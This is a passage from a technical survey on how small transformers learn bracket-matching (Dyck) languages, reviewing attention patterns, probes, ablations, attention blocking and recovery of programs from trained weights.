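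Their transformer has one layer, one head and no positional encoding. Each symbol i has an attention weight α_i and an output weight β_i. If C_i is the number of times symbol i occurs, the output is

Σ_i β_i · C_i exp(α_i) / Σ_j C_j exp(α_j)  −  1.

A hand-written solution sets β_s = 2, makes α_s large, and sets every other weight to zero. If s occurs, it gets nearly all the attention and the output is close to 2 − 1 = 1. If s does not occur, the output is −1.

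Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that gradient descent can make the error as small as desired in three phases: one step on the output weights, one large step on the attention weights, and then further training of the output weights. Taking the attention step first fails for at least one choice of s. When all the output weights are equal, moving attention between symbols doesn't change the output, so the attention weights receive no gradient. The output weights must differ in a useful way before training can adjust attention to the right symbols.

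With 50 symbols, the trained models behaved accordingly:

| Training plan | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| attention weights only | 50% |
| output weights only | 86% |
| attention step, then output weights | 76% |
| output step, attention step, output weights | 100% |
| all weights together | 100% |

The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that only one set of weights changes at a time. The main theorem uses exact gradients over all possible strings, and a corollary extends it to a limited sample. For a task that requires two symbols to be present, the three-phase plan reached only 93%, compared with 99% for ordinary joint training. Still, researchers have proved in this case that gradient descent arrives at essentially the hand-written solution. The work covered here includes no comparable proof for bracket matching.

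### From parity to brackets

After parity, the existence of the depth-matching network can count only as weak evidence that trained models match depths.

The failure on parity does not carry over to brackets. The four-layer architecture that could not fit eight-bit parity solved bounded bracket strings of 256 pairs when trained on that length. Average sensitivity also gives no reason to expect a failure on brackets. On random strings of 100 round brackets, Dyck-1 as a yes-or-no question has an average sensitivity of about 0.31, compared with 100 for parity. The figure is low mainly because only 0.16% of such strings are balanced. Most bracket experiments, however, use correct strings and causal masks, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers neither.

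Predicting a closing bracket is more like FIRST than PARITY, because the answer is the type of a single earlier symbol. On long strings, diluted attention is therefore the more likely problem. The symbol's position also changes from string to string, which makes the task harder.

The depth-matching network may also be fragile. It relies on layer normalisation to enlarge a depth signal that shrinks as 1/i at position i. With a depth limit of 10, the numbers that encode depth at position 1,000 are at most 0.012, so an offset of 0.01 left over from training would badly distort them. No theorem shows that every bracket network has this weakness, and training might find one that avoids it.

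## Attention patterns in trained bracket models

If training finds the depth-matching network, the attention patterns should show it. The first layer should attend evenly to all earlier positions, and the second should read almost only from the last unclosed bracket. With a start symbol in front of "([])", the second layer of such a network reads as follows:

| Symbol | ( | [ | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
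| Reads from | itself | itself | ( | start symbol |

In an attention pattern that researchers call stack-like, each position attends to the last bracket that is still open. In "([])", each opening bracket attends to itself, "]" attends to "(", and no bracket is open after ")". Some trained models have this pattern, and others solve the task almost as well without it.

### The effect of a start symbol

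A year before the depth-matching network appeared, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. There was no depth limit. As in the later tests by Altabaa and colleagues, a string counted as correct only if the model predicted the full set of legal next symbols at every position. Some models had a start symbol and others did not. The table gives the percentage of longer strings they got right, with LSTMs for comparison:

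| Model | Test length | Dyck-1 | Dyck-2 | Dyck-3 | Dyck-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with start symbol | 76–100 | 100 | 93.34 | 93.18 | 93.78 |
| Transformer with start symbol | 102–126 | 100 | 58.82 | 66.88 | 72.38 |
| Transformer without | 76–100 | 100 | 14.52 | 32.62 | 42.94 |
| Transformer without | 102–126 | 98.88 | under 1 | 5.50 | 9.08 |
| LSTM without start symbol | 102–126 | 99.64 | 73.20 | 65.06 | 60.24 |

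Under such strict scoring, the 58.82% on Dyck-2 corresponds to being right at about 99.5% of positions.

Ebrahimi and colleagues defined a measure called compatibility to compare the second layer with a stack. A string passes if, at every closing bracket that leaves another bracket open, at least one head gives its largest attention weight to the last unclosed bracket. With a start symbol, all strings of the training lengths passed, and so did a high proportion of longer ones. Accuracy and compatibility fell together as strings grew from 50 to 100 symbols, with a correlation of about 0.9 or more.

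Without the start symbol, almost no Dyck-2 strings passed, even at 40 to 50 symbols, where the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. That model must have found the right bracket in some other way, which the paper does not identify.

The start symbol may matter because of the limits of counting by averages. These models had no positional encoding, and their first-layer attention was almost uniform with or without a start symbol. Without one, uniform averaging gives the same value at every position in an initial run of opening brackets. After "([()", the second layer should read the "[", but it cannot use that average to distinguish the "[" from the "(" before it. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed a similar difference in "((()))". Nearly all the vectors entering the second layer pointed in the same direction without the start symbol, whereas the three opening brackets were distinguishable with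 it.

Compatibility is a lenient measure, since the largest weight can be well below 1 and only one of the four heads has to be right. The published attention patterns are more convincing, because in some of them nearly all the weight is on the predicted bracket. But the two-layer models showed no such pattern on Dyck-1, where counting is enough and a single layer solved the task perfectly.

### Accurate models without stack-like attention

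In 2023, Wen and colleagues looked for the same stack-like attention pattern and mostly did not find it. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention differed from one random initialization to the next, and adding a positional encoding also changed it.

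Some of these models used the single-number encoding from the depth-matching network, so they had the position information needed to implement it, but they usually learned a different solution. This is good evidence that high accuracy on a small bracket language does not imply stack-like attention.

Wen and colleagues also replaced the first layer with fixed vectors for each bracket's type and depth. One version used the same depth directions as the depth-matching network. Most of the resulting patterns were still not stack-like, and the patterns changed with the learning rate. These runs are weaker evidence, because a fully stack-like pattern was impossible. The vectors did not encode position, so the second layer had to give equal weight to all opening brackets of the same type and depth, including those already closed.

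The 97% threshold is also less strict than it sounds, since a model that only just met it would get every closing bracket right in only about two thirds of 26-symbol strings. Some of the models may therefore have learned only part of a solution. But the models with fixed uniform attention reached over 99%, so the lack of stack-like attention does not by itself explain the errors.

An attention pattern can also look meaningful when it has nothing to do with the answer. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings, and it reached over 90% accuracy. Its attention went mainly to closing brackets, which looks like part of a parsing method but doesn't help with copying. The model can copy without attention because the residual connection can carry each symbol to the output.

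### What the variation score measures

To put a number on the differences between training runs, Wen and colleagues compared attention patterns entry by entry:

variation(A, B) = Σ_i Σ_j (a_ij − b_ij)²

Here a_ij and b_ij are the weights that position i gives to position j in two different models. Identical patterns score 0. Each row of weights adds up to 1, so a row in which the two models attend to entirely different positions adds 2 to the score. The test string was "]](((())))", and each average covers models from 40 random starts:

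| Second-layer attention | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Trained, single-number positional encoding | 2.20 |
| Trained, no positional encoding | 2.27 |
| Random patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained, first layer fixed to type and depth | 0.24 |

Two models would score about 2.20 if each of the 16 rows had roughly a quarter of its attention on a different bracket, or if they disagreed completely in one row and hardly at all in the others. If all 40 runs had learned the stack-like pattern, the average would be close to zero. But a score of 0.24 shows only that the runs resemble one another, not which pattern they share.

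Attention patterns can differ by much more than the random baseline. Random rows spread their weight thinly over many positions, so any two differ only a little, while two sharply focused patterns that never agree would score about 30 on this string. When Wen and colleagues trained on prefixes instead of complete strings, the average score rose to 11.92 with the positional encoding and 14.51 without it. Some of those models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the beginning. A score near 2.85 therefore does not mean the attention is random.

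Further experiments used two or three bracket types, depth limits of 4 or 8, and a slightly different architecture. The score for random patterns was 3.33.

| Layer | Range of average variation |
|---|---|
| First | 0.05–0.23 |
| Second | 5.1–9.3 |
| Third, where present | 23.6–25.7 |

The first layers were nearly the same in every run, and in the three-layer models their attention was close to uniform. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found almost uniform attention in first layers. Both results fit the first step of the depth-matching network, but the two studies differ on what happens after that step.

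### A trained model that matches depths

The closest match to the construction came from models trained on a larger bracket language, Dyck-(20, 10). In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer, one-head models on 200,000 strings of up to 512 symbols. The models learned a vector for each position and used 32 numbers per vector. The tests scored closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners.

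The first layer attended broadly to the whole prefix, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets pointed in opposite directions, as they should for computing depth. In the second layer, the direction of the query and key vectors encoded depth, and their length increased with position. A longer key in the right direction gets a higher score, so this could serve the same purpose as the construction's term j/n, which favours the latest bracket at the correct depth. The second layer gave most of its attention to the last unclosed bracket.

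The match was not exact. The first layer gave extra weight to the beginning of the string, and its values also encoded bracket type and position, neither of which is necessary for calculating depth. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model might be running another algorithm alongside depth matching.

The models were almost perfect on bracket structures absent from training, but reached only about 75% on strings with deeper nesting. This failure is not evidence against depth matching, because the hand-built network for a limit of 10 would fail too. Its depth direction comes from the pair (12 − depth, depth), and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so all depths from 12 upwards get practically the same direction.

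When the trained model predicted the wrong bracket, it had often attended to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow. Each symbol changes the depth by exactly one, so depth is even at even positions and odd at odd ones. The query and key vectors strongly encoded whether depth was even or odd, which makes it easy to tell depth 4 from depth 5, but telling depth 4 from depth 6 takes a finer measure of depth. The hand-built network doesn't favour this even-odd distinction, and it most easily confuses neighbouring depths.

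Friedman and colleagues also replaced the second layer's softmax with hard attention, without retraining. Accuracy changed little on most test sets but improved slightly on deeper nesting. On those deeper inputs, the original model often gave the correct bracket the largest weight but still predicted the wrong type. For example, if a round bracket gets 40% of the attention and three square brackets get 20% each, the square brackets together outweigh the round one. Hard attention uses only the round bracket, so the model predicts the correct type.

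The same problem limits the hand-built network, whose softmax must sharpen as strings grow. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* tested a milder remedy in 2025 by training 100 two-layer transformers on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 symbols. Models that normalised after the attention step did better on longer strings than those that normalised only before it. Normalising restores the size of a signal diluted by averaging, but it cannot remove what the wrong brackets contributed. The study did not examine where the bracket models attended, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

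### Why a simplified copy can fail on new strings

Part of the evidence that these models match depths comes from plots of their query and key vectors, which have 32 coordinates each. Friedman and colleagues made the plots using singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They tested whether such a simplification is accurate by running the model on the simplified vectors.

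One kind of copy kept only a few of these directions. Another clustered the queries and keys and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. With 16 clusters, this copy closely resembled the construction, since most query clusters corresponded to a depth and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth.

A copy with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the full model on new strings with familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, their predictions diverged, and the full model was more accurate. A copy with eight directions also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the full model still often succeeded.

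A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose a copy keeps the distinction between odd and even depths and loses the finer measure of depth. It then reads the latest opening bracket whose depth is odd or even as required:

| Prefix | Current depth | Correct bracket | Bracket the copy reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ([] | 1 | ( at depth 1 | ( at depth 1 |
| ([{}] | 1 | ( at depth 1 | { at depth 3 |

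The copy can err only when a more recent opening bracket is too deep by an even number of levels. On a test set with few such cases, it would appear to describe the model accurately. The real copies made this sort of error, tending to attend to a position an even number of steps too early in the string.

Friedman and colleagues give two explanations for why the simplified copies did worse than the original model. They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training strings, so anything that matters only at greater depths hardly affected the choice. The method also discards features that account for little of the variation between vectors, and such features can still matter a great deal. Using more varied strings might solve the first problem but not the second. Replacing softmax with hard attention needs no data, but that copy did better than the original model.

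The researchers repeated the test with four-layer models trained on Java functions. Simplified copies were again less faithful on unfamiliar data, in this case code in other programming languages, and the gap was larger for closing brackets than for spaces or keywords. Deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference, perhaps because the next bracket can often be predicted from the surrounding code.

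The plots support the claim that the second layer compares depths, but they do not show exactly how it does so. To establish that, the simplified account has to predict the model's mistakes on new strings as well as its successes on familiar ones.

### Balancing brackets with random interior weights

A transformer may not need trained attention weights to handle a single bracket type. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas gave two-layer transformers random weights and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. Training adjusted about 90,000 weights and left about 25 million in the attention steps and MLPs at their random values. The task was to decide whether a string of up to 60 round brackets was balanced.

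| Vector width | Random interior | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.3% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 92.3% |

These accuracies are medians over ten random starts. Zhong and Andreas think poorly chosen training settings probably caused the 92.3%. Training only the output layer of a random network also gave 92.3%, so both sets of models may have learned the same incomplete rule. Training only the embeddings gave 100%.

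A wide random network contains a huge number of different computations, and the learned embeddings can map the brackets to vectors for which one of those computations is useful. Zhong and Andreas found that most of the variation in the 1,024-coordinate vectors lay in about ten directions. They explain this by saying that balancing brackets needs very few directions, and they support the explanation with a small construction of their own.

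The network's first layer computes depth divided by position, like the Dyck-1 network that averages errors. The second layer attends to the position where this number is lowest, choosing the latest in a tie. The string is correct exactly when that position is the last one and its value is zero. For "())(" the values are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, so the second layer attends to position 3 and the network rejects the string. Uniform attention in the second layer can also solve Dyck-1, so networks that solve even the simplest bracket language can have different attention patterns.

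Zhong and Andreas also replaced attention with a plain running sum and trained the rest of the network. This model reached 97.32% accuracy without learning where to attend. We can therefore infer very little about a model's attention from high accuracy on one bracket type.

The experiments on networks with random interiors did not test languages with several bracket types, where the order of the open brackets matters. These networks can do more than count, though. They also reached 100% on a task that requires finding an earlier marker and reporting the value next to it, and their attention went to the relevant positions. A wide enough random network might therefore find the last unclosed bracket as well.

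### Do more types and deeper nesting favour retrieval?

The studies used very different settings. Sharma and colleagues' models, included for comparison, fail when researchers block attention to the last unclosed bracket.

| | Types | Depth limit | Training length | Positional encoding | First layer | Vector width | Second-layer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Andreas | 1 | none | up to 60 | learned | random | 16–1,024 | not reported for brackets |
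| Wen and colleagues, main runs | 2 | 4 | under 28 | single number or none | trained or fixed | 50 | mostly not stack-like |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | 1–4 | none | 2–50 | none | trained | 256 | stack-like for several types with a start symbol |
| Friedman and colleagues | 20 | 10 | up to 512 | learned | trained | 32 | mostly stack-like |
| Sharma and colleagues | 20–40 | 10–18 | up to 512 in the main runs | learned | trained | 64 in most runs | stack-like |

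One hypothesis is that models retrieve the last unclosed bracket when there are many bracket types and deep nesting, and are freer to use other methods when there are few types and shallow nesting. Vector width may be the reason. For Dyck-(2, 4), the cancelling network needs 8 directions, which fit easily into the 50 coordinates that Wen and colleagues used. For Dyck-(20, 10), it needs 200, far more than retrieval does, and these would have to overlap and so interfere with one another in the 32 coordinates of the models of Friedman and colleagues.

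Results for the largest languages fit this idea. In the models of Sharma and colleagues, the second layer put about 98% of its attention on the last unclosed bracket even for Dyck-(40, 18), where cancelling would need 720 directions but the vectors had only 64 coordinates.

The models of Ebrahimi and colleagues fit this explanation less well. With 256 coordinates and only two bracket types, they had ample room to cancel pairs, because strings of 50 symbols can be at most 25 levels deep. Yet they learned stack-like attention when they had a start symbol and lost it when the symbol was removed, although the types and depths stayed the same. Having few types therefore does not prevent retrieval, and other details of the setup can matter more.

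Wen and colleagues also tried three bracket types with a depth limit of 8, and the second layers of their models still varied widely between runs. This is a weak test, because 24 directions, one for each type at each depth, also fit into 50 coordinates, and strings of fewer than 28 symbols rarely reach depth 8.

String length could also explain these results. A string of 26 symbols has at most 13 matched pairs, while one of 512 can have 256, so training on long strings would penalise inexact cancelling regardless of the number of bracket types. The number of heads also differs, and with four heads a researcher has more chances to find one that looks like a stack.

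Separating these explanations would require changing one setting at a time. For example, a researcher could train the same architecture on Dyck-(20, 10) with vectors of 32 to 512 coordinates and measure how much attention goes to the last unclosed bracket. If lack of space favours retrieval, that share should fall in at least some runs once the width is well above 200. Training on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of up to 512 symbols would test the effect of length in the same way.

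## Interventions: which parts trained models use

A model can attend to a symbol without using it, as in the copying model whose attention resembled parsing. Measuring how much attention goes to the last unclosed bracket therefore does not show that a model needs that bracket. Finding a quantity inside a model does not show that the model uses it either. A linear predictor can recover depth from any vector that keeps the counts of opening and closing brackets, whatever the model does with those counts.

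The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier steps that no later step uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example from a language model, where the internal features most closely aligned with a truth probe had much less effect on the model's answers than features that the model also used.

### Four tests on one string

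After "([{}]", the depth is 1 and the last unclosed bracket is the "(" at position 1, so the only legal closing bracket is ")". Researchers can study how a model arrives at this answer in four ways:

- A probe is a simple predictor that they fit to the model's vectors. Given the vector at position 5, a good depth probe outputs 1.
- In an ablation, they remove something from the computation. If w is a unit vector in the direction that the probe uses, they replace the vector h with h − (h · w)w and check whether the model still predicts ")".
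- To block attention, they set the score between position 5 and the "(" at position 1 to −∞. Softmax then shares the lost weight among the other positions.
- In activation patching, they also run the model on "[[{}]", where it should predict "]". They copy one vector from the first run into the second. If the prediction changes to ")", that vector carries the information that matters.

The last three methods change the computation, so they can test whether the answer depends on a given part, while a probe only shows that the part contains the information.

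### Depth probes in counting models

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on Dyck-1 and on Shuffle-Dyck with two, four and six bracket types, then looked for nesting depth in the layer's output. Even linear probes could read the counter for each bracket type.

A powerful enough probe might memorise its training data, so Tiwari and colleagues also fitted probes to randomised depth labels. These probes did little better than guessing. As a further check, the team used Tracr to compile a program for Dyck-1 into a transformer and confirmed that their probes could find depth there too. This shows that the method detects depth in a network known to compute it, but the method might also detect depth in a network that represents it without using it. Tiwari and colleagues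 explicitly made no claim that their models used the counters.

### Blocking the last unclosed bracket

Sharma and colleagues applied all four methods to two-layer, one-head transformers. The base models, which used vectors of 16, 32 or 64 coordinates, learned Dyck-(20, 10) from 10,000 strings and predicted 98.2% to 100% of long-distance closing brackets correctly. Four more models, all using 64-coordinate vectors, learned harder languages from 200,000 strings each.

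In the base model with 64 coordinates, a probe on the second layer's output identified the type of the last unclosed bracket every time. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the nesting tree. When the researchers fitted the depth probe to short strings and tested it on long ones, its correlation fell to 0.18, yet the model still got at least 99.4% of the closing brackets right.

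They then blocked second-layer attention to the last unclosed bracket in the four harder models. The last column gives the accuracy of guessing among the bracket types.

| Language | Normal accuracy | With that bracket blocked | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

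Accuracy dropped by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen position. The remaining accuracy is almost exactly that of a random guess. The model probably reads some other bracket instead, whose type is right only by chance. It evidently has no other way to find the answer.

Patching also identified second-layer attention as the same step. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket, kept the cases where this made the model predict the wrong closing bracket, and copied in vectors from the original run at five points in the network. Copying the vector at the predicting position before second-layer attention repaired essentially none of the errors, and copying it afterwards repaired all of them. They acknowledge that the perfect score is guaranteed, because everything after that point depends only on the copied vector. The failure before attention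 is more informative because it shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached the predicting position. Changing a bracket's type does not change any depths, so this experiment cannot test whether the model uses depth.

Results were similar in a small test on artificial sentences, where the model had to match a verb to its subject across up to three distracting nouns. Blocking the verb's attention to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, and the model failed only when this attention was blocked in both layers.

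### Removing depth from the same models

Removing the depth directions that the probe had found did not lower accuracy at all in the harder models. For distance, the researchers compared the probe's directions with random ones in the base model:

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Drop for the probe's directions | Drop for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
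| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Random directions probably do more damage because they overlap with the ones that encode bracket type. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model encodes depth but does not use it for prediction.

That conclusion depends on where they removed depth. They fitted the probes to the final layer's output and appear to have removed the probe directions there too, after the second layer had attended to a bracket. In the depth-matching network, the second layer needs depth to select that bracket. Afterwards, depth only determines whether another bracket may open or the string may end, and the long-distance score measures neither. Removing depth from the final layer's output would therefore not lower the hand-built network's score either.

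A related result suggests that the removal was also incomplete. Sharma and colleagues removed the direction their probe used for the type of the last unclosed bracket, and accuracy fell much less than when they blocked attention. They take this to mean that the model uses the bracket's type in the attention pattern and not in the vectors. But the output layer computes its prediction from the final vector alone, so that vector has to contain the type, and the small drop can only mean that enough information about the type survived the removal.

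In an appendix experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested depth and distance closer to where a depth-matching network would need them. They removed the probe-aligned directions from the second layer's queries and keys and recomputed the attention. The weight on the last unclosed bracket, normally about 0.98 or more, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 for 16 and by 0.89 for 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also reduced the weight strongly. They accept that these directions help compute the attention, which fits the construction much better than their main result does.

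This evidence has two gaps. First, it lacks a comparison with random directions, which did more damage than the probe's own directions in the earlier test. Second, a probe that predicts depth as a single number finds only one direction, so subspaces of 8 or more dimensions probably come mainly from the distance probe.

Friedman and colleagues made four-direction copies of nearly identical models, and the results support the same conclusion. The copies worked on familiar bracket structures, and their strongest directions encode depth and position.

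### Removing depth from a counting model

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It repeats the setup of Tiwari and colleagues and adds the ablation they had left for later. Singh trained one-layer models on Shuffle-Dyck until they made no errors on the validation strings, then fitted a linear probe for one of the counters. Removing the direction that contributed most to the probe's predictions reduced the share of strings the model got entirely right to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

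However, knowing the depth is almost enough to solve this task. The model has to list all the symbols that may come next, and a closing bracket is legal exactly when the counter for its type is above zero. Singh removed the depth direction from the final vectors and passed them straight to the output layer. That layer is linear, so the final vectors had to contain directions that separate zero from positive counts.

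Suppose a vector's component along the direction for round brackets is 0 when none is open and at least 1 otherwise. Suppose also that the output layer allows ")" when this component is above 0.5. Removing the direction makes the component 0 everywhere, so the model never allows ")" and makes a mistake in every string that contains a round bracket, even if its five other counters still work. Scoring whole strings also magnifies small losses, as it did in the tests on longer strings.

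Singh's experiment shows that the output layer uses the direction the probe found, which Tiwari and colleagues had not tested. It does not show how the layer before the output layer computes the count, and Singh suggests intervening in the middle of the network next.

### Information that survives an ablation

Both studies assume that removing a probe's direction removes the information. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, lists this as a common assumption in probing studies. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested it by fitting a new probe after the ablation.

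Jiang's transformers had four layers and 128 coordinates, and learned to report the current depth in Dyck-(2, 10) strings of 40 symbols. A probe on the first layer's output predicted depth perfectly. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, the transformers' accuracy fell by nearly a third, but a new probe still predicted depth perfectly.

Removing the coordinate a probe uses can leave the same information elsewhere in the vector. For example, if a vector's two coordinates both hold the value y, a probe may use only the first. Removing that coordinate turns (y, y) into (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model fails if its later layers use the first coordinate and works as before if they use the second, but y is still in the vector either way. So the collapse in Singh's models does not show, as Singh suggests it does, that they had no other copy of depth. Nor does the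 lack of an effect in the models of Sharma and colleagues show that depth was unnecessary.

Jiang then repeated the procedure, each time fitting a new probe and removing its direction too. After 32 rounds on the first layer's output, the transformers had lost 83% of their accuracy above chance, compared with 4% after removing 32 random directions. After 100 rounds, a new probe could still predict depth with 31% accuracy, compared with 9% for guessing. The comparison with random directions was less useful by then, because removing 100 random directions out of 128 also eliminated 59% of the transformers' accuracy above chance.

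These models predictably need depth, because they were trained to output it. In another experiment, Jiang changed only the training target. On the same Dyck-2 inputs, some models learned to name the type of the last unclosed bracket and others to report the depth. Jiang tested them on pairs of prefixes with the same symbol counts and the same last four symbols, so that neither could be used to infer the type. After the third layer, a probe could identify the type with 96% accuracy in transformers trained to name it, but with only 54% accuracy in those trained on exact depth, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

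Jiang also removed the probe direction for whatever each transformer had learned to predict. At the most sensitive layer, the transformers lost on average between 71% and 95% of their accuracy above chance, with no clear difference between depth and bracket type. One direction is enough to separate two bracket types but not 20 or 40, which may be why removing the type direction had much less effect in the models of Sharma and colleagues.

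Even in a model trained to report depth, the effect of removing a probe's direction depends on the layer. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a pretrained language model with 24 layers, on this task. The probe was most accurate after the 23rd layer, but removing its direction there reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by only 4%. The largest average reduction, 21%, came after the tenth layer, though it varied widely between runs.

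### Is there a real disagreement?

| | Sharma and colleagues | Singh | Jiang, main transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck-(20, 10) to Dyck-(40, 18) | Shuffle-Dyck, 2 to 8 types | Dyck-(2, 10) |
| Model's output | next symbol | all legal next symbols | depth |
| Role of depth | a possible means of finding the right bracket | decides which closing brackets are legal | the answer |
| Where the researchers removed it | apparently after the second and last layer | after the only layer | after the first of four layers |
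| What they scored | long-distance closing brackets | every position and whole strings | every position |
| Effect | almost none | nearly every string wrong | 83% lost after 32 rounds |

The results are compatible. Singh and Jiang removed depth information from models that had to output depth or something that follows directly from it. Sharma and colleagues removed it after the point where a model that matches depths would need it to choose a closing bracket. None of the three studies erased depth information just before second-layer attention in a model with many bracket types and then checked with a new probe that it was gone.

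Without its depth term, the construction's second layer reads the most recent opening bracket even if that bracket has closed, so in that experiment the model should predict "]" instead of ")" after "([]". This specific mistake would be stronger evidence for depth matching than a general drop in accuracy.

### Retrieving or cancelling

Sharma and colleagues' models clearly retrieve the last unclosed bracket. They have too few layers to work like the hand-built recogniser that cancels pairs in rounds, which needs 11 layers for a depth limit of ten. They also don't match the two-layer network that cancels pairs with uniform attention, because they put almost all their second-layer attention on one bracket.

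The blocking experiment alone would not rule out cancelling. Hiding the last unclosed bracket from the cancelling network removes that bracket's entry from the sum, so that network fails too. Hiding a closing bracket would distinguish the two designs better. In "([](", hiding the "]" leaves the "[" uncancelled at depth 2, alongside the last "(", so the cancelling network cannot choose between "]" and ")". The depth-matching network would be unaffected. The random positions that Sharma and colleagues blocked would include such cases only by chance.

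How these models find the right bracket is less certain. The query and key experiments support depth matching, but one trained model does not fit that account because its specialised attention was in the first layer instead of the second, yet it reached similar accuracy. First-layer attention receives only each symbol and its position, so it cannot compare depths, which the network has not yet computed. Sharma and colleagues leave the explanation open.

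Models with more heads may also be harder to test this way. In Jiang's transformers, all four first-layer heads spread their attention almost identically over the prefix, with slightly more weight on recent symbols, and the MLP then extracted the depth. This resembles the first step of the construction, but no single head is necessary, so removing one might have no effect even though the model depends on the count.

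Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. The sharp difference between models trained on depth and those trained on bracket type disappeared when Jiang examined two language models with 1.4 billion parameters. When the models had similar accuracy on their own tasks, probes could recover the type of the last unclosed bracket about equally well whether the training target was depth or bracket type.

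## Recovering a program from a trained transformer

Probes and ablations examine a trained network one quantity at a time. A more ambitious approach is to start from all the weights and look for a short program that computes the same outputs, which is compilation in reverse. The length-generalisation conjecture suggests looking for such programs in models that still work on inputs longer than those in training. In 2026, Huang and colleagues searched for them in small transformers trained on tasks that included four languages with one bracket type and a depth limit.

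### Rewriting the weights as a program

Their method translates a network into D-RASP, a language related to RASP that keeps the softmax of real transformers. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the symbol and the position number at each place in the string. As in RASP, `select` and `aggregate` together describe an attention head, and elementwise operations represent the MLPs. In D-RASP, however, `select` computes real-valued scores using a matrix or vector that is part of the program, and `aggregate` adds up such scores and applies softmax before averaging. A further operation, `project`, turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

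The translation works because the residual connection only adds. The vector entering the first layer is the sum of a symbol part and a position part. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it multiplies out into four terms: symbol with symbol, symbol with position, position with symbol, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` with its own matrix. The symbol-with-symbol matrix, for example, lists how strongly each symbol attends to every other symbol. The multiplication removes the network's hidden coordinates, which usually have no clear meaning, from the matrix.

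Layer normalisation makes it harder to recover a program from a transformer, because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. Huang and colleagues replace that number with a constant and check that the network still gives almost the same outputs. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer.

The exact program for a network with four layers and four heads per layer has 16,201,616 lines, far too many to read, because every route through the network gets its own variable. Each layer adds four new versions of every existing variable, one per head, and giving each variable its own MLP doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` for every pair of variables, which adds 16 million lines in the fourth layer alone.

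### Cutting the program down

The researchers prune in stages, without ever writing out the long version. They first remove whole connections between heads and MLPs, then single routes, then single pairs of variables inside the attention scores. Each removable piece has a gate, and gradient descent adjusts the gates to keep the outputs close to the original model's while leaving as few pieces as possible. A constant replaces each removed piece, and the same training chooses these constants and the ones that stand in for normalisation.

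The next steps make the remaining pieces easier to read. Where possible, the method splits an MLP with several inputs into a sum of MLPs with one input each. It then tries to replace learned parts with primitives from a library the researchers wrote. One primitive matches each position with the position just before it, and another sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the rest to 0. If no primitive fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. If no primitive fits an MLP, the researchers themselves interpret plots of which inputs raise or lower which outputs.

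A recovery counts as successful if, for at least 90% of inputs, the program agrees with the model at every scored position. The models were trained on inputs of at most 50 symbols, but this comparison uses inputs of up to 150. Huang and colleagues vary the pressure towards short programs to get a range of candidates, then keep the shortest one that passes.

Pruning has to meet this criterion, but substituting primitives afterward can lower the agreement. One model had to find the more common bit in each of three interleaved strings. Its pruned program agreed with it on 92% of inputs, but the final readable version agreed on only 80%.

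### Which models yielded programs

| Tasks | Longer inputs | Number of tasks | Programs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | model generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | model did not | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | model generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | model did not | 3 | 0 |

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, pruning reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to 3. These lines average the symbols read so far, use each symbol's share as its score, and pick the symbol with the highest score. Pruning the 56-line program of a one-layer model left the same three lines. The method also recovered a retrieval program from a model that copied strings without repeated symbols. This program finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol after it.

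Some of the nine successes with formal languages mean little. Three of the recovered programs contain no attention, and the program for strings made only of 1s is a constant.

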